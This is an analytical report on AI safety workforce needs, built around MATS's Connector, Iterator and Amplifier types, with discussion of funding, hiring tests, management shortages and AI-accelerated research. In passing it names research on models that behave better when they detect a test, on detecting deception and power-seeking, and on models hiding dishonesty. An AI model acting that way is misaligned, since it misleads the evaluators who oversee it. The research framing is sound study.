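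Tsvi anticipated the reply that people already in the field are the best available judges of what it needs. Tsvi answered that they may be, but that it also matters how much they know about turning effort into progress. Newcomers should help with existing work if those people know a lot about this, and try something else if they know little. Tsvi had the impression that, at least a couple of years earlier, nearly all experts would have agreed that their own alignment plans would not work.

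Another commenter imagined a field with 10,000 people working on interpretability and ten on the theory of agents, the mathematical study of systems that pursue goals. Almost all the jobs, money and ready-made projects would be in interpretability, and most researchers would probably call it the most promising direction, but it would not follow that MATS should train almost everyone for it. The example is extreme, but it shows that hiring demand can reflect an agenda's past size as well as its merit.

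None of this shows that the present approaches are failing. Kidd told Haimes that people who dismiss them all tend to use arguments so general that they could rule out anything, and asked how such people would recognize a good new idea. Tsvi had already given a partial answer in a 2024 exchange with someone else, which was to argue that any solution must deal with a certain difficulty and then check whether a piece of research even tries to. A funder can use this test to rule out bad ideas, but not to determine which of the remaining ones will work.

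Kidd and Tsvi also disagreed less than it sounded. Kidd wants a portfolio with room for new approaches, and Tsvi did not ask everyone to abandon existing research. They differed over how to divide the money and people. Tsvi would move a lot of both to promising newcomers who want to work on the core difficulties independently, whereas Kidd still regards the central approaches as the best bets.

### Paying for work without a plan

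Tsvi doubted that a talented young person who wanted to spend three years thinking about alignment from scratch could get a year's salary, with a review at the end. Tsvi theorized that funders rely on a vague sense of what matters, absorbed from thousands of small interactions. If everyone talks about existing agendas, open-ended work comes to seem unimportant. Few people then apply to do it, and funders can truthfully say that they see no good candidates.

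Kidd thought this sounded like a case for more exploratory PhDs, since a PhD student can have three to five years of funding and, with a hands-off supervisor, considerable freedom. Kidd could also make grants through the funding platform Manifund, and he offered to consider applicants who needed money for such a PhD.

Tsvi was not persuaded, because a PhD student works among people who judge success by publications. Tsvi knew of about a dozen professors on one list of academics interested in AI safety, and perhaps one or two of them would be happy to support a student who was really exploring. One PhD fellowship asked applicants for a technical specification of their research, which nobody can write for an idea they have not had yet.

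Kidd also was not sure that stipends of one to three years with no questions asked would be a good use of money, even if he had much more to give away. Recipients would also need mentors, useful feedback, other support and sometimes access to the most capable models. This agrees with what interviewees had told MATS about how Connectors develop, since a stipend gives them time to think but not people to argue with.

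The closest thing to a shared proposal was to revive Refine, a three-month incubator for new alignment ideas that Shimi had run in 2022. Kidd said he would consider funding something like it. Tsvi liked the idea but thought conceptual work needed about ten times as long to get going, or two and a half years. Even then, Tsvi would not have required participants to have found a new direction, as long as established alignment thinkers judged that they were well on the way to one. Tsvi offered to help plan such a program, and perhaps mentor in it, if someone else ran it.

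## Iterators, who run experiments within existing agendas

An Iterator can start contributing much sooner than a Connector. According to yams and colleagues, if a newcomer is already technically skilled and cares about AI safety, a program that supplies a research problem and a community will fairly soon have "an arguably useful researcher". That was one reason MATS weighted its intake toward Iterators. But frontier labs most wanted experienced Iterators, and a fellowship is too short to produce them.

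### Fast feedback

Iterators make a guess, run a quick experiment that could prove it wrong, and use the result to choose the next experiment. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model behaves better when its prompts contain signs of a test. The researcher might take twenty test prompts, remove those signs, and compare the model's answers to the two versions. If the answers barely differ, the researcher can try another idea after an afternoon's work. If they differ a lot, a larger experiment is probably worth the computing time.

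A researcher who finishes one experiment every working day gets 50 results in ten weeks, five times as many as one who needs a week for each. According to yams and colleagues, Perez contributed to so many projects partly because he made good use of "frictional time", presumably the gaps while code runs or a machine is busy. Their other examples of Iterators were Olah, Hendrycks and Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind.

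Experienced Iterators also choose better experiments. They make strong predictions about how an experiment will turn out, and they know what they will run next when computing power becomes available. They can act on a result without first turning it into a formal finding, which saves time but presumably makes their reasoning harder for colleagues to check. Beginners may work on a problem only because they have heard that it is useful, and they solve many easy ones. They become more selective and ambitious later.

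"Inexperienced" here mostly means new to AI safety. yams and colleagues found that Iterators had almost always proved themselves in another field first, often as very productive engineers in industry or academia.

Iterators still lack research taste. Kidd told Haimes that he had read a lot about how to develop it but had not found a solid method for teaching it. He thought the main way to develop it was "more reps", meaning forming hypotheses, testing them and working out which were right, with or without a good supervisor. yams and colleagues thought that Iterators also had to take part in the field's wider discussions. Other people are often better placed to judge whether a question mattered, even when an experiment can show whether the researcher's guess was right.

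Some Iterators develop quickly with practice, others develop slowly, and some never lead a team. Kidd thought the alumni who had really succeeded were extremely hardworking and carried on after their hypotheses failed, though he admitted he might be projecting a general theory about conscientiousness onto them. Iterators who never lead a team still do useful work, but a Connector who never finds a good idea may have produced little after years of reading.

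### Who can use a beginner

Some of the frontier labs' backlog only needed someone to run the experiments, but questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments took more skill. If a lab wants to know whether a training method makes a model more honest or just better at hiding its dishonesty, somebody has to decide what would count as evidence, design a series of experiments and change the plan as results come in. A beginner would need a lot of guidance, probably from the same busy people who had let the backlog build up.

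The other obstacle was the size of the labs' codebases. Many developers would risk "drowning" in one as large as Anthropic's or OpenAI's, yams and colleagues wrote. Code quality also matters more in a shared codebase than in a three-month project that nobody continues, because colleagues build on good code after an experiment ends and have to work around messy code.

Small organizations wanted Iterators with some experience, though not necessarily a lot. yams and colleagues did not explain the difference. A likely reason is that a founder with fewer than ten staff can direct an Iterator personally. Small organizations were also generally short of money, so they may have been unable to compete for the people the labs wanted.

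A program that recruits Iterators early in their research careers therefore prepares them better for small organizations than for the jobs that frontier labs most wanted to fill. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes a similar imbalance across technical research, with strong pipelines of young researchers but too few senior people to mentor them. Fellows with years of engineering experience are an exception, since they may need only research experience.

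### How to recognize an Iterator

yams and colleagues offered two rules for spotting a strong Iterator. If two postdocs have spent the same time in academia and one has substantially more papers or GitHub commits (saved changes to code) of the same quality, that one is the better Iterator. The other rule was the one about CodeSignal, under which the faster of two applicants with equal scores is the stronger.

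Both rules reward speed, which suits people who work in fast loops, but a programming test can't show how well someone chooses experiments. A researcher who runs 50 experiments and learns something useful from one in ten gets five useful results. A researcher who works half as fast runs only 25 in the same time, but also gets five useful results if one in five succeeds. The test would favor the first researcher, although the two are equally productive. Counting papers comes closer to measuring results, but only if somebody can judge the papers' quality.

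The commenter who called these rules an overclaim also had practical objections. Two equally good papers can differ tenfold in the work they took. Some projects never lead to a paper, often because a manager dropped them, and some researchers have built careers on getting their names onto as many papers as possible. The commenter also thought that CodeSignal mostly rewards practice with a small set of programming patterns and overemphasizes speed. A senior engineer should care more about whether other people can read and maintain the code, which is what a lab with a huge codebase needs.

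The commenter still thought these measures were useful for sorting a large number of applicants. Kidd replied that MATS did not want to rely too heavily on either test scores or publication counts.

Nanda's MATS stream tests applicants with a task that is closer to real research. They spend about ten hours on a mechanistic interpretability problem, coming up with their own hypotheses and research directions. Kidd told Haimes that this was extremely good at picking out very good people, but he called it an extreme example because it takes so much effort. A thousand applicants would together spend 10,000 hours on such a task, or about five years of full-time work.

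In the second study, employers told MATS that three-month fellowship projects were often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. They wanted evaluations from AI safety researchers whose standards they knew, and gave little weight to ordinary academic references because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

Newcomers often can't supply such an evaluation. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) described applying to several fellowships with two references. One was a manager at an insurance company where yeedrag had spent a summer red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The other was a professor with whom yeedrag had written a paper outside AI safety. Both could vouch for yeedrag's work, but an AI safety employer might not know how high their standards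 were.

### Paralegals and lawyers

Haimes passed on a friend's worry that the field was training "paralegals, not lawyers". Paralegals help existing lawyers work faster but don't start cases of their own. Haimes asked whether a field as new as AI safety was overinvesting in Iterators before it had enough people who could open new areas of research.

Kidd thought the comparison mischaracterized Iterators. He said they have strong research taste and do more than carry out tasks as engineers. They form and test new hypotheses within an existing paradigm, as applicants to Nanda's stream do in their first ten hours.

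That describes experienced Iterators better than beginners. yams and colleagues had written that beginners may rely on someone else's judgment when choosing a problem, and their rules for identifying Iterators did not test for taste. Nanda's applicants also don't represent the average fellow well, since few mentors can ask applicants for ten hours of work. The paralegal comparison therefore partly fits people just entering a program. It fits less well over a whole career, because a paralegal usually needs a law degree to become a lawyer, while an Iterator can gradually make more of the decisions about what to study.

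Haimes said the question came from meeting one or two MATS alumni while working with Apart Research, which runs its own fellowship. They had very good technical skills but were weaker at forming a rigorous hypothesis, testing it and analyzing the results. One or two people out of several hundred can't show how common the problem is, but they do suggest that someone can complete MATS as what Haimes called a "half iterator".

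Kidd first replied that the best alumni had become MATS mentors or led teams at labs, and that a few people account for most of the impact in fields like this one. But Haimes had asked about alumni who fell short, and the success of the best ones is little evidence about them. Kidd also said that MATS rarely rejects people who are really good, but Haimes had described the opposite mistake. Kidd's claim is also hard to verify, because MATS sees much less of the people it turns away.

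Kidd then said that he seemed to be "pushing blame aside" and described how MATS tries to teach research taste. It runs workshops and seminars, but mentors differ substantially in how much they help fellows form hypotheses, and Kidd did not think MATS could fully make up for a weak mentor. The main check is the research plan fellows submit partway through. Only the mentor's feedback counts more in deciding who gets an extension, and MATS also uses the plan when recommending people to employers. Most fellows who apply for an extension get one, so the plan probably does more to give them practice justifying their research than to screen out those who can't.

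### How many Iterators one direction can absorb

One commenter thought that 100 people would use up most of the easy problems in interpretability, but said that adding more people might still be worthwhile if advanced AI is close, because the field would then need usable results quickly.

yams argued that the need for Iterators probably held even if advanced AI was further off, and would have raised the figure of 100 by "a few" orders of magnitude. That implies something like 10,000 to 100,000 people. Set against the Anthropic team's 2024 estimate of perhaps 50 full-time jobs in mechanistic interpretability, even the lower figure would have let the area grow about 200-fold before it ran short of easy problems. yams gave no calculation to support this, but even a much lower threshold would have left plenty of room at the time.

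The argument rested on the size of the backlog, but a long list of experiments doesn't show that the later ones are as valuable as the first. If researchers start with the most promising experiments, each additional Iterator works on something slightly less promising. yams noted that a direction could use even more Iterators if they had enough taste to design their own follow-up experiments. This is another reason to distinguish experienced Iterators from beginners, who depend more on the existing list.

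yams also compared AI safety to physics just after a great theoretical breakthrough, when, in a line attributed to Paul Dirac, "second-rate physicists could do first-rate work". Those physicists had a successful new theory to apply. AI safety has no comparable theory, and yams mentioned its many conflicting models as a sign of how much routine work there was to do. They could equally be a sign that it needs better theories first.

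yams did agree with the commenter that more of the same kind of talent has diminishing returns, and favored mixed teams for that reason. If yams's comparison with 30 Iterators is right, a team of five Iterators would gain more from one Amplifier and one Connector than from another 25 Iterators. yams therefore wanted readers to treat the priority on Iterators and Amplifiers as advice for at least the next few months, not as a claim that the field would never need more Connectors.

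A research direction can also become less attractive while there are still experiments left to run. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025) reported that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had shifted over the previous year from an ambitious attempt to reverse-engineer models to problems whose solutions would directly help advanced AI go well. The team used experiments to measure its progress on these problems. After a change like that, a backlog of reverse-engineering experiments is worth less to the team.

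Iterators are well suited to changes in research direction because they are less attached to a single agenda than Connectors are. They can also help initiate such changes. Nanda, one of MATS's four examples of the type, helped set out a new direction for a whole team.

### Research engineers and production engineers

The member of Anthropic's interpretability team who had argued for the importance of managers also thought the 2024 report underrated research engineers. The commenter cited *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a 2024 paper in which the team found millions of features, or internal patterns that often match recognizable concepts, inside a Claude model. The commenter wrote that the paper would have been "completely, 100% impossible" without research engineers to solve some very hard engineering problems.

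yams answered that research engineer was "a pretty Iterator-specced role", although its technical requirements differed from those of a research scientist. Someone with a software background could prepare for it by running experiments that required them to build many of their own tools. yams guessed that MATS fellows who worked on AI control, or on evaluations of what models can do, could become strong research engineers, and that CodeSignal would help to find such people.

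This gives research engineers a place in the scheme, but it stretches the meaning of "Iterator". The 2024 table lists machine-learning engineers separately and ranks them below Iterators at small organizations, and Kidd later insisted that an Iterator was more than an engineer. Some research engineers fit Kidd's description because they design experiments and write the code for them. Others mainly build tools that let colleagues run experiments, and may rarely choose a hypothesis. A timed programming test makes more sense for finding the second group than the first.

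In its second study, MATS also found a division within the frontier labs between safety researchers, who explore and test new ideas, and production engineers, who build the successful ones into the systems the company runs. The engineers have to satisfy many requirements at once. For example, a change that reduces a model's harmful answers might also make it worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. According to MATS, nobody can study this work outside a frontier lab, and it takes senior software skills that people usually acquire over years in industry.

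Labs fill most of these production jobs from their existing engineering staff, who know the company's systems and standards. Fellows from outside have a better chance at research jobs, especially if they have specific expertise, such as in evaluating language models, or are strongly committed to the mission.

A production engineer may be an excellent Iterator, someone who makes fast progress by running experiments within an existing agenda. A lab could therefore want many more Iterators and still offer few of those jobs to MATS alumni. The 2024 report did not separate research from production work, so it is unclear how much of the labs' demand for Iterators was open to outsiders.

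Employers suggested giving fellows access to shared computing clusters and a large codebase, where they could submit changes and coordinate with other engineers as they would in a company. This would help fellows learn to navigate a production codebase, which employers reported as one of the main skill gaps. It would do less to teach the trade-offs of changing a commercial model, since fellows would still be outside the lab.

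### What the fellowships offer

Iterators learn within existing agendas, so what they learn depends heavily on the choice of agenda. Garg (2026), in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, collected projects and mentor streams from the public lists of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp, and labeled each by research theme. Garg treated each project as a senior researcher's bet, and wanted to see where the field was betting on new people.

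Counting themes is a good way to see which subjects the programs favor, but it can't show whether they train people mainly in established directions. A theme such as mechanistic interpretability includes both routine experiments and attempts to rethink the subject. Projects also have different numbers of fellows, so the most common theme may not have the most.

The 137 projects that SPAR, a part-time research program, listed for spring 2026 show why Iterator work is hard to count. One project aimed to detect signs of deception and power-seeking inside a model before it acts. SPAR filed it under alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability, so a simple count would include it three times. The project was a typical job for an Iterator because it applied an existing technique to behavior that Anthropic had already described. Another project looked for regulatory precedents for screening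 orders of synthetic DNA, which is very different from running experiments on language models.

The structure of the MATS program is better evidence that fellows mostly work in existing directions. MATS says that in a typical stream, mentors guide fellows through projects related to the stream's agenda. But in one large stream, which several mentors run together on subjects from AI control to model welfare, fellows can either pitch their own projects or choose from the mentors' ideas. Most fellows therefore start from one of many agendas that senior researchers already support.

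MATS decides which agendas to include when it chooses mentors. Kidd told Haimes that 275 people had applied to mentor in one summer cohort and that MATS, with advice from 30 experts, had rejected about 80% of them. It accepted roughly the top 10% automatically and rejected the bottom 40%. About half of the successful mentors came from the group in between, where MATS considered returning mentors' past ratings and looked for new mentors who would add variety. Kidd said that MATS had often used its places to support less popular agendas, and compared this to making 20 different "moonshot" bets.

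That leaves room for unusual research, but only if the advisers do not rank its mentor near the bottom. Kidd originally modeled the panel on the experts Coefficient Giving consulted about grants. He denied that MATS chose mentors to please funders, and said that Coefficient Giving now trusted MATS to make its own decisions. But if the two organizations still consult similar experts, researchers pursuing an agenda those experts dislike may struggle to get either funding or new Iterators.

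## Amplifiers, who manage and scale teams

A team that keeps hiring Iterators eventually needs Amplifiers to manage them. In 2024, MATS found that organizations with 10 to 30 FTE wanted Amplifiers even more than they wanted Iterators. AI safety employers struggle to find good managers, even though such people are common in the wider economy.

### What an Amplifier does

yams and colleagues described Amplifiers as people who know enough to be useful as researchers but are much better at communicating and managing. They rarely come up with research ideas the way Connectors and experienced Iterators do. Some run field-building projects, and others serve as lieutenant to someone with stronger research taste. The best of them do whatever most needs doing, even if it carries little prestige, and anticipate what the organization will need next.

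Kidd's 2024 slides listed Oliver Zhang as one example. He co-founded MATS and left to help found the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Zhang became its chief operating officer, working alongside Dan Hendrycks, whom MATS had classed as an Iterator.

Research managers at MATS are a more everyday example. According to the slides, they help fellows set goals, stay productive and make good use of their mentor's time, and they help mentors keep track of the research. If a fellow has spent two weeks on a failing experiment and is putting off telling the mentor, a research manager can notice and help the fellow prepare for the next meeting. The mentor still decides what to try next, and the fellow runs the experiment.

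About 18 months after the 2024 report, Kidd told Haimes that he describes Amplifiers as plural, liminal and relational. By "plural" he meant that they do several kinds of work, such as management, communications, strategy and operations, and also have some technical understanding. By "liminal" he meant that they stand between two groups. They are more technical than most operations or communications staff and can follow a research paper, but they don't usually work on the internals of language models themselves. They are "relational" because they measure their results by how much other people benefit.

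Kidd thought the closest equivalent in the technology industry was the technical program manager, who coordinates engineering teams. They may write little code, but they have to understand what goes into writing it to judge whether a schedule is realistic.

These descriptions differ on how technical an Amplifier has to be. yams and colleagues first described Amplifiers as people who could be useful researchers, but later wrote that they usually hold non-technical roles and often have "non-zero technical experience", which is a much lower standard. Kidd said that many great Amplifiers have no technical master's degree or PhD, and rely on people skills, some technical context and perhaps a technical co-founder. Far more people meet the lower standard, so the size of any shortage depends on which standard an employer uses.

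### Operations staff and research leads

Haimes suspected that people with technical training were avoiding operations jobs that would suit them as Amplifiers. Kidd replied that operations jobs and Amplifier jobs were quite different, and that effective altruists had for years wrongly called everything except research "operations".

Operations staff handle things like contracts, payroll, offices and events. Kidd said many of those at MATS can read machine-learning papers but typically lack a technical program manager's experience in research or engineering. Most had worked in operations at effective companies, and some had founded companies. MATS's research managers had mostly done academic research, AI safety research or data science, and a few had been product managers.

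People can become Amplifiers from a background in either research or operations. Kidd thought that a researcher could learn operations by joining a well-run organization, but that technical skills were harder to pick up on the job. He therefore expected most Amplifiers of this kind to be former researchers who had burned out or wanted to work more with people. He included himself, since his research in physics and then AI safety had involved less contact with people than he wanted.

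In practice, the boundary between Amplifiers and operations staff is loose. MATS counted most of its staff as Amplifiers in 2024, and in the same interview Kidd included "people operations" among the jobs growing organizations needed Amplifiers to do. A reported shortage of Amplifiers may therefore include some operations jobs.

Research leads also run teams, but they differ from Amplifiers in that they decide what the team should study and need the taste to decide well. Haimes took MATS's aim of producing future mentors to mean that it was producing Amplifiers. Kidd corrected him, saying that mentors and research leads do very technical work and that he thought they accounted for most of the benefit of MATS's selective admissions.

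Employers often want one person to manage both people and research. Kidd said on The Cognitive Revolution that hiring a great people manager who also has the necessary research experience meant "trying to hit two bullseyes". Google avoids this by dividing the work between research managers and people managers, and MATS does something similar with its mentors and research managers. Splitting the role makes each job easier to fill, but researchers then answer to two people, who may disagree about whether to drop a failing project.

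### Why the need appears near 20 people

As yams and colleagues found, founders can usually manage an organization with fewer than 10 FTE themselves, and the need for Amplifiers becomes strong near 20 FTE. Organizations of that size wanted help managing people, projects and research, and didn't require the new hire to have an Iterator's speed or a Connector's vision.

yams's estimate that one manager can support 5 to 10 Iterators fits this pattern. A single founder with nine staff is already near the top of that range. Two founders can manage up to 20 people between them, but only if neither has much else to do, and founders also have to raise money and direct the research.

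Amplifiers are also worth more to larger teams. If an Amplifier makes every colleague 10% more productive, a team of five gains the equivalent of half a researcher, while a team of 20 gains two. At equal salaries, the team of five would do better to hire another researcher, and the team of 20 to hire the Amplifier. The 10% is only an illustration, but the gain grows with team size at any fixed percentage.

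The threshold varies with how much supervision researchers need. Kidd said that managers at OpenAI had 10 to 20 people reporting to them, and that one person on Anthropic's alignment science team had 18. Experienced researchers who need little supervision can work this way, but a team of beginners would need more managers much earlier.

Larger organizations need managers who can also build systems. *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes these jobs. A chief operating officer helps make strategic decisions and then sets up the hiring, pay and management structures to carry them out. A chief of staff takes on some of an executive's work, and might start by answering email and later run a whole hiring round.

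80,000 Hours knew of one AI safety nonprofit that planned to grow from about 40 staff to about 80 within a year. By yams's estimate, 40 new researchers would need four to eight more managers, who would also need someone to manage them.

### Vision against willingness to compromise

Several interviewees at growing organizations told MATS that they wanted an Amplifier with strong research vision and taste, but had noticed that people with those qualities tended to be worse at collaborative skills such as compromise. Because the jobs required collaborative skills and the existing leaders could supply the vision, these employers looked mainly for people skills and some familiarity with AI safety. They avoided people with strong opinions on strategy who might not cooperate with the current leadership.

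That was a sensible way to fill the jobs, but the pattern they noticed may come partly from who applies. Suppose vision and willingness to compromise are unrelated, and a quarter of people have both, a quarter have neither, and half have only one. If those with both are already running teams and those with neither don't get interviews, everyone the employer meets has exactly one of the two qualities, and vision seems to make people uncooperative.

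The interviewees' position may also have influenced their impressions. A candidate with a strong vision is likely to disagree with a founder whose vision differs, and the founder may see this as unwillingness to compromise. yams and colleagues concluded that Connectors might benefit from working on their people skills and willingness to compromise. That is reasonable advice even if the two qualities are unrelated in the wider population.

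Employers filling more senior jobs seem to care more about judgment. One expert told 80,000 Hours that they would give up several years of management experience for a candidate who could clearly stand in for the organization's leaders on strategy, such as how to budget if advanced AI might arrive soon. Both kinds of employer wanted someone whose judgment the leaders could accept, even though their preferences seem opposed, and strong opinions are much less of a problem when the leaders share them.

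### The shortage in 2026

Kidd told Haimes that Amplifiers were the "low-hanging fruit" of field-building. He called them the dominant hiring need at organizations with 10 to 30 full-time-equivalent staff and said larger companies wanted them almost as much as Iterators. In its second study, MATS also found growing demand for Amplifiers, especially in governance.

Later publications agree, though several draw on Kidd. In January 2026, 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* called research management a substantial bottleneck after a conversation with him, adding that his views matched what other leaders were saying. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, whose author collected the evidence that April, also singled out research managers as particularly hard to find, but relied heavily on Kidd and MATS.

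Two surveys, one by 80,000 Hours and one by a grantmaker, provide more independent evidence. In both, AI safety organizations had most trouble filling senior management and operations jobs, including chief operating officer, chief of staff, director of operations, and senior program or people manager. The surveys are therefore stronger evidence of a shortage of people who can run organizations than of a shortage of research managers in particular.

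The April review divided operations into "hard" and "soft". Hard operations covers work such as finance and law, for which organizations can usually hire outsiders. Soft operations includes managing programs and talent, and usually requires knowledge of the field. Senior operations staff were especially scarce because most candidates were either juniors who shared the organization's aims or experienced people who did not. Some of the evidence was unpublished, including the author's five interviews with senior operations professionals.

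The author also wrote that there were "close to no pools" of experienced field-builders outside AI safety. When a commenter found this hard to believe, the author replied that such people existed but were hard to find because they had no shared professional community and their job titles rarely mentioned field-building. Another commenter was not persuaded and pointed to the labor, religious and health movements, and to the Sierra Club, a 130-year-old American environmental group with about four million members.

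Other movements employ many people who know how to recruit and organize, as the commenters said. But an AI safety field-builder also has to judge which projects deserve people and money, and the author argued that nobody could learn this in another field or from a reading group. An environmental organizer might be ready to run a volunteer program long before they are ready to advise a donor.

Not every employer feels the shortage. *AI safety is maturing* (2026) reported on seven interviews, two of them with the same person, and one written response. The leader of a small, established research organization said that operations hiring was not among its top problems because a referral had recently filled the gap. Someone who matches candidates to employers said that about half the roles they matched each year were close to AI safety operations. That shows plenty of hiring, but matched roles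 are not evidence of a shortage. Most of the interviewees worked in field-building or governance, so the study provides little evidence about technical teams.

### Why so few managers arrive

yams and colleagues had called Amplifiers plentiful in the general labor market but found too few arriving in AI safety. This apparent contradiction comes partly from using one name for two groups. People with good management skills are plentiful. People who combine those skills with research experience and a knowledge of AI safety are not, and MATS's definition of an Amplifier asks for the combination. yams and colleagues half recognized this when they suggested that knowing the field's culture might go with weaker people skills, which would leave few people strong in both.

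Outsiders do apply for these roles. According to the April review, many openings for "generalists" (the field's loose term for people in management, operations and field-building) attract hundreds of applicants, but almost none meet the employer's expectations. Kidd said MATS had recently hired only 2% to 3% of its operations applicants. Low status can't be the main reason employers reject most applicants, though it may put some people off applying.

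A more likely reason is what employers call a lack of "context". 80,000 Hours described experienced professionals who applied for jobs that matched their background and received an early, vague rejection. Often they had not shown that they understood AI safety or the organization's priorities. Managers also find it harder to prove their judgment, because they have no equivalent of a researcher's published papers. Many employers rely on personal referrals instead, which are hard to get after 15 years in another industry.

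*New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) described 13 professionals with an average of 15 years' experience, in fields including technology, law and operations. They called entering AI safety the most complicated career transition they had made. All 13 had at least tried to enter the field, so the difficulty may be greater for people who considered it and decided against it.

People disagree about how much AI safety context a manager needs. Several interviewees in *AI safety is maturing* thought that a competent senior professional could learn enough for most generalist roles in weeks, whereas professional judgment took years to develop. If so, employers should hire experienced managers and teach them about AI safety. A commenter who had run an AI safety group in Australia and New Zealand doubted this, at least without a lot of individual mentoring. The commenter thought an accountant might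 be happy to remain an accountant, but that someone hired without a good grasp of strategy could not safely be promoted very far.

Both can be right about different jobs. A project manager who keeps a research team on schedule can ask a colleague technical questions. A chief operating officer deciding which research team should grow needs much more technical knowledge. Employers who demand that much knowledge from project managers are making their own shortage worse.

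Status better explains why some researchers who could become managers don't. 80,000 Hours observed that people who want to do good through AI safety generally want to do research rather than manage other people's. When some of Kidd's staff visited AI safety offices and said they worked in operations, people looked disappointed. Kidd blamed an elitist academic culture, and thought podcasts, including 80,000 Hours' own, had unintentionally contributed by interviewing mostly researchers.

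Pay probably matters less for research managers than for operations staff. Kidd said that the market paid much less for operations than for technical work and that MATS followed the market, though it gave staff incentives to take on project management. Research managers' pay varies widely. In 2026 the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative's listing *Research Manager, AI Safety* offered $100,000 to $145,000 in Massachusetts. Another research manager job, listed on effective altruism's *Opportunities Board*, offered $170,000 to $260,000 in San Francisco but also involved guiding the research's technical direction.

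For comparison, MATS's residency for independent researchers pays $155,000 to $285,000, according to Larkin's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026). The more technical manager would earn about as much as these researchers, and the other would earn less than any of them. Two advertisements for jobs in different cities can't establish a general pattern, but they suggest that a strong researcher doesn't have to take a pay cut to manage research.

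Training programs steer people toward research by selecting for research skill. According to the April review, this shuts generalists out of the main way to learn about the field and prove their commitment to employers. Even the organizers of university AI safety groups, who might seem suited to field-building, mostly want to become researchers. Kidd said that relatively few MATS alumni had taken Amplifier jobs. One who did, Claire Short, became a research manager at MATS and also founded a mentoring program for women.

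### Programs that train Amplifiers

Kidd told Haimes that he knew of no clear training route for Amplifiers and thought founders were better served. He expected a good program to look very different from a research fellowship, because Amplifiers get results by helping other people do better work. Haimes added that feedback would be slower and less clear. An Iterator may learn within an afternoon that a guess was wrong, but a manager may wait months to find out whether a difficult conversation helped.

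Since then, several programs have begun to train people for non-research work. The Astra Fellowship, run by the Berkeley research center Constellation, offers field-building alongside technical safety, governance and strategy. It now lasts five months and pays $8,400 a month, according to Larkin. The participant who wrote the April review had spent six months on the field-building track, which provided a mentor, useful connections and time to learn full-time. They could not imagine becoming a field-builder from outside the AI safety community without a similar opportunity. This is the account of one satisfied participant, who had already organized an effective altruism community before the fellowship.

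Constellation also runs the Generator Residency with Kairos, an organization that supports university AI safety groups. The first cohort came to Berkeley for three months in the summer of 2026, and *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes their projects. Matt Handzel was chief of staff at a new organization and mostly worked on recruiting. Eliana Du was chief of staff to the head of a team at Constellation, with tasks ranging from email to the search for a chief executive. Other residents did work closer to an Iterator's, building tools for AI welfare research.

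Some of the residency's projects have continued. By November 2026, Larkin listed two programs that came out of it: M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals, and the Longitude DC Intensive, which helps technical people move into policy. These are good early results for field-building, but they don't show how many residents found lasting jobs as managers. The residency is also much smaller than the research programs. If 2,000 to 2,500 people finish technical research fellowships in 2026, there will be 74 to 93 of them for every Generator resident.

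MATS has added a track, *Founding and Field-Building*, for founders, field-builders and "general managers" because it thought the field had more promising ideas than people to lead them. Fellows build something new with weekly guidance from people who have run organizations. One stream includes operational work to scale up an alignment research team. In another, generalists match thousands of people in a database with organizations that might need them.

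The track still depends heavily on selection. Applicants to one stream are expected to have either a strong record in AI safety operations or impressive experience elsewhere, such as helping to scale a startup or spending five years at a top consultancy. The track may be better at bringing capable managers into the field than at teaching people to manage. MATS introduced it in the autumn 2026 cohort, which finished only on December 4, so it is too early to know where the fellows will end up.

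People can also try the work before leaving their current job. *Concrete generalist projects in AI safety and how to do them* (2026) reports that SPAR has added a category of generalist projects, with mentors from Constellation, Kairos and elsewhere. For research management, *Advice for budding research managers* recommends mentoring part-time for Algoverse, which runs an AI research program. Mentors there manage people and projects and comment on research plans, while other staff provide the technical expertise. Algoverse trains new mentors.

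Many organizations promote junior staff who already understand their work instead of hiring managers from outside. 80,000 Hours found this common among employers who had struggled to hire experienced people. The new managers then have to learn management on the job, usually without any training. Joe Hajj, another Generator resident, interviewed more than ten AI safety managers about the difficulties they faced, wrote a curriculum based on their answers, and began piloting workshops in people management.

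## How AI that does research work changes which type is wanted

MATS made its 2024 ranking when people still wrote most of the code and ran most of the experiments. AI now does much of that work at frontier labs, and employers and MATS staff have tried to predict which type will be in greater demand. Most technical organizations expected it to be Connectors, while Kidd expected Amplifiers.

### When one stage of research gets faster

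AI shortens some stages of a research project more than others. The stages left to people then take up most of the time and limit how much a team can finish.

Suppose a team spends 10 hours choosing a research question, 80 running experiments, and 10 checking the results and coordinating with colleagues. If AI cuts the experiments to 8 hours, the project takes 28 hours, and the share spent on choosing, checking and coordinating rises from 20% to about 71%. Even if the experiments took no time, the project would still take 20 hours, so AI that speeds up only the experiments can't make this team more than five times as fast.

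The three types overlap in the stages of research they do, so AI that does research work need not shift demand from Iterators to the other two types. Experienced Iterators also choose questions within an agenda, and they are often the best people to check whether an experiment measured what it was supposed to. If they do most of the choosing and checking, employers will want them more than before. Employers will have less need for beginners who mainly run experiments.

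The answer also depends on how many good questions a team has waiting. A team with 100 hours a week used to finish one of these projects a week and can now finish about 3.6, so a list of 50 questions that would have lasted 50 weeks now lasts 14. After that the team needs more questions and perhaps a new agenda, which makes a Connector more valuable. A lab with a long backlog would reach this point later than a small organization with a short one.

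The other stages may not stay at 10 hours either. People often need longer to check work they did not do themselves. If checking and coordinating rise from 10 hours to 30, the project takes 48 hours, and that stage accounts for about 63% of the total. If AI learns to catch its own mistakes, the same stage could shrink. Predicting which type will be wanted therefore depends on predicting which stages AI will speed up next.

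### What employers, Kidd and Teichman expected

Employers interviewed in late 2025 still strongly preferred Iterators, but MATS reported that most of the technical organizations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years. On The Cognitive Revolution in January 2026, Kidd predicted that Amplifiers would probably be the most wanted type "in the next year or two". Teichman, answering a reader of the second MATS report, described labs looking for something like a Connector and an Iterator in one person.

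| Forecast | When it should come true | What it assumes about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Connectors become more valuable | By late 2027 | AI takes over most day-to-day experiments but remains worse than people at setting agendas |
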